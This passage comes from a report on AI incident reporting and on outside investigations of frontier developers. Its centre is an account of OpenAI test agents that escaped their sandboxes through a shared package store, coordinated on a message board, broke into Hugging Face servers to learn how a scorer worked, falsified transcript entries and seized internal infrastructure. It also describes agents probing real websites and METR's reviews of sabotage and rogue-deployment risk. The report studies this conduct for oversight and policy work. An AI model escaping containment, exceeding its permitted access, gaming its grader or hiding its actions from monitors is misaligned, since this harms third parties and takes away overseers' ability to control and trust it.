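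In November, both sides of another incident published reports. Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, had been testing how AI agents behave. In three events in October, the agents probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* states that the agents accessed no private data. This claim is more credible from Epoch than it would be from the evaluator, because Epoch runs the site and can confirm which messages its staff sent. Epoch might still prefer not to admit a leak, so its server logs would be better evidence than its statement. Only the evaluator can explain what task the agents were working on.

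Government testers can also check whether similar behaviour appears under different conditions. Willison quotes AISI's technical paper, which reports 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts at two cybersecurity challenges. The agents' attempts to attack real people and organisations failed. AISI's test used a different environment from OpenAI's, so the Hugging Face breach is harder to blame entirely on one company's faulty sandbox. AISI urges caution, because its own design choices contributed to what happened.

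AISI also looked for corroboration of its own account. Before publishing, it notified GitHub, the software platform the agents had used, and GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its terms of service. AISI also planned an independent review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models.

Other accounts are harder to corroborate. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by the company in September, explains that the models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. The owners of those systems can confirm the intrusions, but Anthropic's finding that the models did not try to conceal anything is based on its own reading of its transcripts.

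An evaluator may be the only party able to explain why an incident happened. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a test in which the security company gave a fictional business a name that turned out to match a real website. The models had internet access, and in a handful of runs they tried to break into the real site. The site's owner would have seen attacks from an unknown source and had no way to know that they resulted from a coincidence of names.

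Sometimes the only available evidence of an incident is the traces left on the receiving end. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, used public web records to find two crude and unsuccessful hacking attempts, one against the US Department of Education's civil rights data and one against Canada's national archives. They also found aggressive probing of sites belonging to the White House and several federal departments. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists the model and operator behind one pattern of newspaper searches as unknown, so nobody knows whom to ask for a transcript.

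### What incident databases can count

Researchers use public databases to study incidents in bulk. The AI Incident Database holds more than 2,000 reports of harm from AI systems, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that gathers incidents from the news. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the few independent databases rely mainly on news and other public reports.

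Such a database can establish that somebody published an allegation on a certain date, and readers can follow the links to check what was alleged, but its editors usually can't examine the logs. Several articles about one event may also rely on the same source. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) repeats the count of visa forms from Curi and colleagues' article, so a database listing both articles would have only one source for that count.

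The numbers are even less reliable as a measure of how often AI systems misbehave. The number of published incidents is roughly:

published incidents = runs × incidents per run × share found × share published

Consider two hypothetical developers.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs | 10 million | 1 million |
| Incidents per run | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Actual incidents | 100 | 100 |
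| Share found | 50% | 10% |
| Share of those published | 20% | 20% |
| Incidents in the database | 10 | 2 |

Developer B's agents are ten times as likely as Developer A's to cause an incident in any given run, but the database has five times as many incidents from Developer A. Someone choosing a supplier by the number of incidents in the database would pick Developer B, even though its agents are riskier.

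A rising count of incidents has the same ambiguity. In September 2026, *Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) relayed an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour. Agents may have started behaving worse, but companies had also started looking much harder, partly because of the summer's events. To separate these two explanations, researchers would need to know how many runs each company searched, and how.

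AISI's 19 instances in 122 attempts come much closer to a rate, because the institute published the number of attempts. But they came from two difficult hacking tasks with the models' safety filters turned off, so they provide little evidence about how an agent would behave in an ordinary task such as booking flights.

Databases also differ in what they count. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines incidents as events that caused or could have caused real-world harm, and notes that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025. Under that definition, the visa forms were probably a near miss, because none of them went through. They seem to be a full control incident under the federal guidance, because the model went beyond its task. In California, they probably do not count as a critical safety incident.

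### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's brief explains how legislators could close the gaps in the state and EU rules. The table pairs each recommendation with a 2026 case in which it might have made a difference.

| GovAI's recommendation | Relevant case |
|---|---|
| 1. Make near misses reportable | The visa forms, none of which the State Department processed |
| 2. Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use | The Hugging Face and Medicare breaches |
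| 3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | The Hugging Face breach, where OpenAI chose to let investigators in and limited what they could examine |
| 4. Require more reliable ways to identify whose agent acted | The newspaper searches by an unknown model |
| 5. Specify which data developers must preserve | The Medicare breach, which OpenAI documented 54 days later |
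| 6. Pilot safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports | The German wiki, which OpenAI apparently kept quiet about for months |
| 7. Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry | The escapes from test environments at several organisations |

The first two recommendations would cover most of the incidents that state laws now miss. Arnold and Llerena reach a similar conclusion, but they would require a report when an event could change the public's or the government's understanding of the risks, for instance because it was unexpected or revealed a security failure. This test fits the purpose of reporting better than a list of injuries does, but a company's lawyers would find it harder to apply. Arnold and Llerena therefore want an agency to have limited authority to refine the rules as it learns which events matter.

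Identifying agents may be the hardest of the seven to do well. A developer could have its agents sign their web requests, so that a website's owner would know whom to contact. But the owner would most need the signature when an agent has escaped its controls, and such an agent may not sign its requests. Developers could also publish the network addresses that their test systems use, or keep a searchable record of every outside server their agents contact. Such a record would let a developer answer a victim's inquiry within hours, even if the agent had hidden its identity.

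### Would mandatory reporting discourage testing and candour?

A duty to report could backfire. Developers find many incidents while testing dangerous abilities, so a company could have fewer to report by running fewer tests. It could also write vaguer reports, because its lawyers would see the legal risk in candid ones. Hoefer observes that a candid report, which explains what failed and what engineers knew at the time, would help prevent the next incident but would also be valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor.

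The most direct answer is a safe harbour, a rule that protects companies from some legal consequences of what they report. Kolt and colleagues suggested one for developers that take part in a reporting scheme. For a voluntary scheme, they also suggested something like a bond, which each developer would pay beforehand and get back gradually as long as it participated in good faith.

A safe harbour can encourage honesty or just excuse negligence, depending on its terms. In US aviation, a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, but the protection does not extend to accidents, crimes or deliberate violations. An AI safe harbour along these lines could limit fines for incidents that developers report quickly and fully. It should not cover concealment or remove a victim's right to compensation,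 or a company could escape the consequences of serious damage by reporting it. GovAI's proposal to start with a pilot programme makes sense, since nobody yet knows how much protection is needed to change developers' behaviour.

Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies anonymise and aggregate some of their reports. A regulator could learn that agents had left their sandboxes 40 times in a quarter without learning which company's agents they were. This would make reporting less frightening, but it would also make the reports nearly impossible to corroborate, because a victim can't compare its server logs with a quarterly total. As a compromise, each developer could keep the individual records and give the regulator their hashes when it files the total. If the regulator later had doubts, it could ask for particular records and use the hashes to confirm that nobody had changed them.

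Neither measure stops a company from avoiding bad news by not looking for it. Arnold and Llerena rely on minimum requirements to address this. If developers have to report what a risk assessment reveals, but the law doesn't specify how thorough the assessment must be, the least thorough company has the least to report. Requiring a minimum amount of testing removes much of that advantage. The same reasoning should apply to searching old transcripts, since the Medicare and Philadelphia incidents both came to light well after they happened.

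There is still no good evidence on how strong the discouraging effect is. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed many incidents in 2026, but state law didn't require them to report most of these, so the disclosures tell us little about how companies behave under a strict duty to report. The German wiki suggests that voluntary disclosure has limits too.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, argues for narrow mandatory reporting duties. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) recommends incident definitions tied to concrete thresholds or categories of harm. It argues that vague definitions lead companies to report different things, and that broad ones produce so many reports that important reports get lost. It would leave near misses and other early warnings mainly to voluntary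 sharing, arguing that companies would share less if taking part in a sharing group could trigger a legal duty to report.

The forum's members have had a voluntary agreement since March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The forum says this sharing has led to concrete safety improvements, but it gives no examples that outsiders could check. Its members would also bear the costs of any broader duty. It published the brief in May, before the summer's incidents showed how much an event below the legal threshold could matter.

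The warning about volume is still worth taking seriously. If developers sent a regulator 20,000 separate reports and each took an hour to read, ten people would need about a year to read them all. California's Office of Emergency Services, which also handles earthquakes and wildfires, is unlikely to have ten AI specialists available for this work.

The volume argument is much weaker against short or periodic reports. Arnold and Llerena would apply light duties to a wide range of events and heavier ones to a narrower group. If an agent attacked another company, the developer could send a brief notice at once and a full account after containing the problem. Less serious near misses could go into a regular summary with the number of runs searched, which would give researchers the denominator that public databases lack. This approach fits the forum's own warning that deadlines which assume a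 finished analysis of causes will produce premature and unreliable reports.

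## The outside investigation of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let three outside researchers study more than a thousand of the agents' transcripts. How much the researchers could establish depended heavily on which records OpenAI gave them and when.

### From the break-in to two reports

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to exploit a known flaw in a program and retrieve a secret string called a flag. Each agent was supposed to work alone in its sandbox, but the sandboxes shared an internal store of software packages called Artifactory. From 8 July the agents used it to reach the internet and leave messages for one another. OpenAI's technical report describes how the agents later ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

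OpenAI did not notice the attack. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer to ask whether its data was safe. On 19 July an alert about its research systems prompted OpenAI to investigate, and a day later staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July. The link between the two events is among the best-supported facts of the case, because each company had collected its records without knowing about the other's.

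Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that in May an OpenAI team saw an agent using a similar message board. On 27 June, responders traced another alert to agents using one during a test, and on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop.

OpenAI and the outside researchers both published their reports on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) focuses on what the agents did and why. The researchers did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication, and the scope of their investigation did not include checking its claims.

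### Terms and methods

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR. Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, joined them as a contractor. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and interviewed nine of its researchers in some depth. METR took no payment, but the team used about $400,000 worth of free credits for OpenAI's models.

OpenAI agreed to seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had proposed a day earlier for such investigations: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour.

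The company also limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the first message boards, in May, and the events of 19 July, when agents took over part of OpenAI's own infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets.

The investigators could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run the internal research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the rest. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the investigators' work.

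The team relied mostly on a copy of the main message board, with over 70,000 messages and files, and on about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. Each source helped explain the other, since many messages made sense only alongside the reasoning of the agent that wrote or read them.

### How the account changed as the data grew

| Visit | Records available | State of the account |
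|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts, then 200 more; the full message record came late on the last day | No confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so transcripts | Better understanding of the agents' reasoning, but doubts about how sophisticated their coordination was |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts | A chronology of the agents' joint projects, and the discovery of falsified entries |

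OpenAI had assembled the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as Hugging Face's web addresses or the flaws the agents exploited. This is a sensible way to start investigating an attack, but transcripts selected this way will nearly all concern Hugging Face, so they can't show what agents on the board were generally doing. The search could also miss agents that attacked nobody but supplied tools or ideas to those that did.

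To test how much was missing from their transcripts, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to the transcripts. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. Six out of 15 is compatible with a true share of traceable messages anywhere from about 20% to 64%, so OpenAI repeated the test with around 300 messages about the attack. It traced 25% of them and put the true share at roughly 30%. The transcripts therefore lacked most of the activity even for the attack they were meant to cover.

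For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule and supplied all 1,196 ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July that contained the message board's address. Because this rule did not depend on what an agent had done on the board, the investigators could now estimate how many of the board's users joined the attack (about 700 of 1,200).

The wider set allowed the investigators to correct some basic misunderstandings. They had thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in messages, was a stage of some joint project, but it was the name of an agent that had given hundreds of assignments to others. They also found that agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, all on a small scale. An earlier search for deception had found none of these entries.

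Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked. The agents wrongly believed that it would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by cheating. The public explanation had been that they wanted to steal the test's answers, but they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task within hours of meeting on the board, more than a day before the attack.

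An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined during the peak hour found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. It classed the scorer as the main motive for about 60 and the solutions or transcripts for about 30. The team had no time to check these labels closely, and the two motives overlap, so the exact split is uncertain.

OpenAI's report, published the same day, still describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. OpenAI could respond to that motive by protecting answers better, but this would not have removed the motive that the investigators consider more important.

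### Tracing 100 messages to their authors

With the final set in hand, the investigators repeated their completeness check. They drew 100 random messages, excluding files, and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the moment when somebody wrote each one. It found the exact action for 93 messages. For six more it found the likely author but not the action, for example because the transcript broke off too early. It could not identify the author of the remaining message. (The categories in the report's table add up to 101, so one count must be off by one.)

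A sample of 100 leaves some uncertainty about the whole board. If p is the share found, n the sample size and z = 1.96, the Wilson formula gives a 95% confidence interval of:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

| What the search found | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The exact action | 93 of 100 | 86–97% |
| At least the author | 99 of 100 | 94.6–99.8% |

Wijk and colleagues conclude that agents in their set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts capture a bit over 90% of it. Both figures are reasonable best estimates, though the sample does not quite rule out lower ones. Using a separate method, the team estimated that resets of the agents' machines had erased 3–4% of their activity, which fits the first row.

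The board held about 63,000 messages, excluding files, so the first interval implies that roughly 2,000 to 9,000 messages lack a matching action in the transcripts. These gaps would hardly affect a finding like the number of agents that joined the attack. They matter more for rare events, because a single decisive exchange could easily be among the unmatched messages.

The check has two other weaknesses. The investigators told the AI agent to keep trying after a failed search, which may have led it to accept some doubtful matches. They also drew the sample from messages that were still on the board when OpenAI copied it, so the sample could not include messages deleted before then.

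### A copy made after the agents had gained control

OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. Agents had obtained administrator access to Artifactory on 13 July and again on 19 July. An administrator may be able to edit or delete anything on a server, so the copy may differ from what the agents originally wrote. An earlier copy, or a hash lodged earlier with an outside party, would have revealed any later changes.

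Wijk and colleagues searched the transcripts for attempts to tamper with messages. They found some attempts but no successes, and saw little reason for agents to alter the board. They considered serious alteration unlikely but could not rule it out. They had no transcripts from the runs that broke into OpenAI's systems on 19 July, so they could mostly see only what the agents did before gaining the ability to tamper.

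The transcripts might still help reveal deletions. The team separately compiled about 110,000 messages from the transcripts, far more than the roughly 70,000 in the copy. It attributes the surplus mostly to failed posts, such as those above the length limit, and partly to duplicates. This is plausible, but a message that somebody posted and later deleted would also appear only in the transcripts. Investigators could take a random sample of the surplus and check whether the server had accepted each post.

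The agents left a little cryptographic evidence. On 13 July, 19 of them published public keys, and they signed 429 messages by the end of the day. But those messages make up less than 1% of the board, and a signature is no help if somebody deletes the whole message.

OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and the investigators saw no sign that it had. The transcripts did not record when each action took place, so the investigators estimated the times from points where an agent saw the current time. In about 139,000 tests of this method, the median error was 12 seconds and the largest was about nine hours.

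The investigators' reconstructed times agree well with OpenAI's chronology. Both reports date the agent's discovery of working Hugging Face credentials to about 9:40 on 10 July, but the investigators mention two credentials and OpenAI counts 14.

### Relying on AI analysts

Most of the transcripts were very long, many of them millions of tokens. If the average were three million, one person reading full time would need nearly a century to read them all. The investigators had six days on site, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents searched every transcript for particular kinds of behaviour and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators read selected passages themselves.

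The AI analysts made mistakes that the team did not notice for some time. One left out a large amount of data from a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten cases, but only three to six were real. Results also varied with the definition used. At least 20% of agents were interested in tampering with their transcripts under a narrow definition, and around 50% were under a looser one that included other ways of deceiving the scorer.

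Bias may be a bigger problem than random error, since GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack. In one case, an attacking agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-sounding description, and the AI analyst's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI analyst, which the team asked to review the case, suggested that the first may have overstated the problem. Part of its reasoning was that other agents on the message board had approved the change, which a human investigator would be unlikely to accept as an excuse because those agents were accomplices.

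Wijk and colleagues did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed if it had. A person can check a quotation against the transcript, whoever found it, but a finding that something was rare is much harder to check. The investigators report that agents rarely reasoned about evading detection by humans, but a sympathetic analyst might overlook or play down such reasoning. That finding therefore deserves less confidence than the account of who did what on the message board.

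Later investigators could measure this problem by hiding 50 known examples of deception among the transcripts and counting how many the AI analysts report. If the analysts reported 40, the investigators could expect them to miss around 20% of similar cases. The investigators could also give the same transcripts to another developer's model. OpenAI might not want to send its records to a rival, but it could run an openly available model on its own computers.

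AI analysts were still the right choice given the time available, although the team believes a competent human with enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

### Was it independent enough?

Critics who welcomed the investigation still objected that the team was too small, the scope was too narrow and OpenAI had too much control over the report. The scope was narrower than METR itself had proposed. According to The Decoder, METR called for companies to log such incidents and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers, to find the motives behind the misbehaviour and how they arose. The investigators could ask about motives, but not about how training had produced them, whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, or whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances.

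OpenAI partly addressed the objection about time by inviting the team back twice. On 3 August, the investigators asked for broader data but offered to proceed without it if they could describe what was missing. OpenAI accepted because assembling the full data would have taken much longer. The next draft stated that the transcripts covered only a minority of the attack. OpenAI then confirmed the gap and gathered the larger set. The prospect of a published report with such a serious limitation may have persuaded the company to provide more data.

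OpenAI's power to redact is harder to defend. The company allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning, but a private version of the report had over 100. It also removed figures on the agents' budgets and some context about how the internal model was trained. The investigators paraphrased other passages and marked the redactions they considered important. They state at the start of the report that, apart from the redactions noted in it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

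That statement makes it hard for a company to suppress an important fact without readers knowing something is missing. The statement works only if investigators are willing to annoy the company. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR depends on good relationships with developers and that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. They write that these concerns influenced their judgement calls in drafting and redaction, but they stand by their substantive claims.

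This is unusually candid and helps readers decide what to trust. The counts and quotations were probably little affected. The emphasis and tone, on which OpenAI also gave feedback, are more likely to have favoured the company. The investigators hope for more invitations, which may have influenced their verdict that the exercise sets an "excellent precedent".

They have a point about the precedent, though. As Platformer notes, nobody required OpenAI to publish this much detail. If METR had insisted on full access and no redactions, OpenAI might have refused, leaving the public with only the company's account. The precedent would be bad if other developers treated these terms as the most that outsiders can expect. A company with more to hide could choose narrower dates, decline a second visit and still advertise an independent investigation.

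### What still rests on OpenAI's word

| Claim | Support from outside OpenAI |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face's records |
| The attack ended on 13 July | Hugging Face cut off the agents' access that day |
| About 700 agents took part | The investigators' AI-assisted count, from transcripts OpenAI supplied |
| The investigators missed no critical steps between 26 June and 6 July | None, beyond a single transcript |
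| The underlying behaviour became more common during training | None |
| The incident did not affect customer data | None |
| Current monitoring would have raised the alarm over a day before the breach | None |

The claims in the last four rows may well be true. OpenAI has published some embarrassing findings, including that training rewarded agents for tampering with their environment. But it has an interest in showing that the problem is fixed, and outsiders have not checked the evidence.

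OpenAI says that its new system, which reads agents' reasoning, would have alerted the security team in time. But in June an alert did reach staff, who identified the message board and let the test continue. Under a new rule, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. The rule addresses the June failure more directly than the monitoring system does, but it isn't yet clear whether staff will follow it during an expensive test.

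The two reports also seem to conflict over the falsified transcripts. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use, but the investigators found falsified entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if the monitors use a different set of logs. OpenAI should clarify this, because its plan to prevent another incident relies heavily on those monitors.

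Some past scores on ExploitGym may include undetected cheating. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit through the intended flaw, but OpenAI reports that its models have never produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, or just 22%. If the creators are right, models must have produced correct answers for some tasks that cannot be solved as intended. This could have happened because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had obtained the flag. However, the creators' estimate could also be too high.

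OpenAI could have published more evidence. Its report omits the agents' exact prompt and contains no code, whereas Hugging Face's report includes code and evidence from its own systems, as Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The investigators partly fill the gap by reporting that the instructions told each agent to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. These instructions make it harder to blame the attack on a careless prompt, but other researchers would need the full prompt to repeat the experiment.

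Some state officials may be able to get more information than the investigators could. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in the week the reports appeared, and that other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve internal documents. A subpoena can cover May or 19 July as well as the week of the attack, and OpenAI cannot redact the findings.

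## Outside assessments that the company can redact

A state attorney general can subpoena a developer's records, but most other outside assessors need an invitation. The company shows them non-public information, and they publish an opinion that carries more weight than the company's own. In return for this access, the company controls which non-public facts they publish.

METR, whose staff helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, has made this bargain repeatedly. It lists pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which have also given it access to models and free usage. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it can probably do without developers' fees, but it still needs a company's permission to get inside access.

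### What each kind of access lets an assessor check

| Access to | What the assessor can check | What the assessor may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Unredacted reports and their sources | Whether the evidence supports the published argument | Evidence the company left out of the file |
| Models, with their raw reasoning | What a model can do in the assessor's own tests | How staff use the model in practice |
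| Internal data | Trends that public products don't reveal | Mistakes in how the company collected the data |
| Staff | What the numbers mean, and where colleagues disagree | Blind spots that the staff share |
| Internal systems | Whether monitoring and security withstand an attack | Weaknesses in systems outside the agreed scope |

Documents are the easiest evidence to share. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied its report before and after redaction, an internal critique of it, and sample data from earlier tests. METR also used an "assurance checklist" to ask Anthropic to confirm assumptions that METR expected its assessment to depend on. It then asked follow-up questions, such as how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors and whether any employee had blown the whistle over the report. Direct questions make it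 harder for a company to mislead by omission, because it would have to give a false answer.

Testing a system can reveal problems that its owner doesn't know about. In March 2026 METR described how one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, and in October it described a similar exercise at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities that even extensive reading and interviewing might have missed.

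Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Akinai (2026) writes in a Japanese news report that six people received company hardware, a workspace and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. If they can search for records themselves, the company has much less control over what they find than OpenAI had in the Hugging Face investigation.

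### From one company's report to four companies

Anthropic argued in a pilot report that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by sabotaging work on their own initiative. In October 2025, METR agreed with this conclusion but not with all of the reasoning. METR had raised 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones in an earlier version of its review. The numbers fell to 3 and 9 in the published version, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems.

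Anthropic also asked METR to judge the redactions in the report. METR considered their scope, the stated reasons for them, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements. It found the redactions small and reasonable. At METR's suggestion, the public report disclosed that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective computing power used to train Opus 4, but not the estimate itself, so readers knew what kind of evidence supported the conclusion.

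METR (2026) again received an unredacted report for its March review of the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) was much harsher in its next review, in May, saying that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. A staff survey that Anthropic relied on was too small, and the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

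The February report had no specific redactions for METR to comment on, but it relied substantially on internal tests and monitoring that Anthropic only summarised. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* did not consider whether leaving out the underlying evidence was appropriate. A company can keep evidence from the public by leaving it out of a report instead of redacting it, and an assessor who reviews only the redactions will not object.

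In May, METR also published the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a joint assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report examines whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small ones, but could not have made them highly robust against the companies' countermeasures.

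Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, the model's raw reasoning, and a wide range of non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved what it could disclose, and METR then wrote a public report that none of them could veto. In a June progress report, METR (2026) said that this access let it put an upper bound on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed.

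METR made a large concession to get the companies to take part. A company could leave without METR telling anyone, as long as it had not yet approved the use of its information. If five companies had started and the one with the weakest safeguards had left, the public report might have looked the same. There is no sign that this happened, but readers cannot rule it out.

METR was open about its other compromises. It contested redactions only when it had fairly strong grounds, avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. These compromises matter little to someone who wants to know whether the industry has a problem, but they make the report much less useful to a regulator deciding which company to inspect first.

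### What a redaction summary tells a reader

The Hugging Face report opened with a redaction summary statement, in which the assessor discloses whether the company removed anything and whether the conclusions depend on the removed material. METR had the right to make the same two disclosures in its assessment of Anthropic, three weeks after it published its current approach to risk assessment on 14 October 2026.

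| METR's assessment | Main access | Anthropic's or the companies' control | What METR told readers about redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal documents, staff | Anthropic redacted its own report | Reasonable, with a few relevant to METR's assessment |
| Four companies, May 2026 | Internal models and information | Redaction and silent exit, but no veto | No important ones beyond those noted |
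| Misalignment risk, 20 October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Veto and redaction | None |
| Research acceleration, 5 November 2026 | Internal data and staff | Redaction | Most of the most informative evidence removed |

The assessment in the third row had the least access of the four, though it might look like the most open. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their review as relatively lightweight, and it predated the new terms. When assessors see more, there are more secrets to remove from their reports. A heavily redacted report based on weeks of internal data can therefore be better evidence than an unredacted review of a single document.

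The statement also depends on what the assessor considers important. In the four-company report, METR let the companies remove several details that supported its main claims, and it did not qualify the statement. If readers learn from a summary only that important evidence is missing, they don't know whether that evidence would make them more or less worried.

### How fast Anthropic's research was speeding up

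METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much faster a developer is improving its models now that AI helps with the research. Outsiders can hardly judge this from public products. The speedup affects how much time governments have to prepare for more capable models.

The fullest summary is Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

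*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR got more access than it had expected, but that Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not get to try the unreleased models, and had not asked to. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

METR's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index by Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. It could date unreleased models by when most Anthropic employees got access to them, which outsiders don't know.

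| Estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| Main AECI analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative AECI analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

According to Brinsa, the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not choices such as which models to include or how to model task difficulty. Most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so the range of 1.1 to 2.9 is a better guide to the uncertainty in the benchmark result.

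METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. The estimate is the ratio of the new pace to the earlier pace, so it is sensitive to errors in the earlier pace. For example, if scores used to rise by 10 points a year and now rise by 19, the pace has increased 1.9 times. If the earlier pace was instead 14 points a year, the increase is about 1.4 times.

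METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace doubled from 1 to 2, for example, it would have reached only about 1.2 without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors besides AI probably played a large role in late 2025.

Interviewees gave different accounts. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, but with AI they tried far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls on the workplace chat service Slack, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work.

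METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, but they don't contradict its estimate. Suppose staff's own work takes 55% of the time needed to produce a better model, and training runs take the rest. Doing that work 12 times faster would cut the total time to 0.45 + 0.55/12 of the original, or about half, which would only double the pace.

The assessment mainly covers tasks with clear answers, and METR is unsure how far the gains carry over to messier work. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described early signs of this. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

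### Two versions of Anthropic's August report

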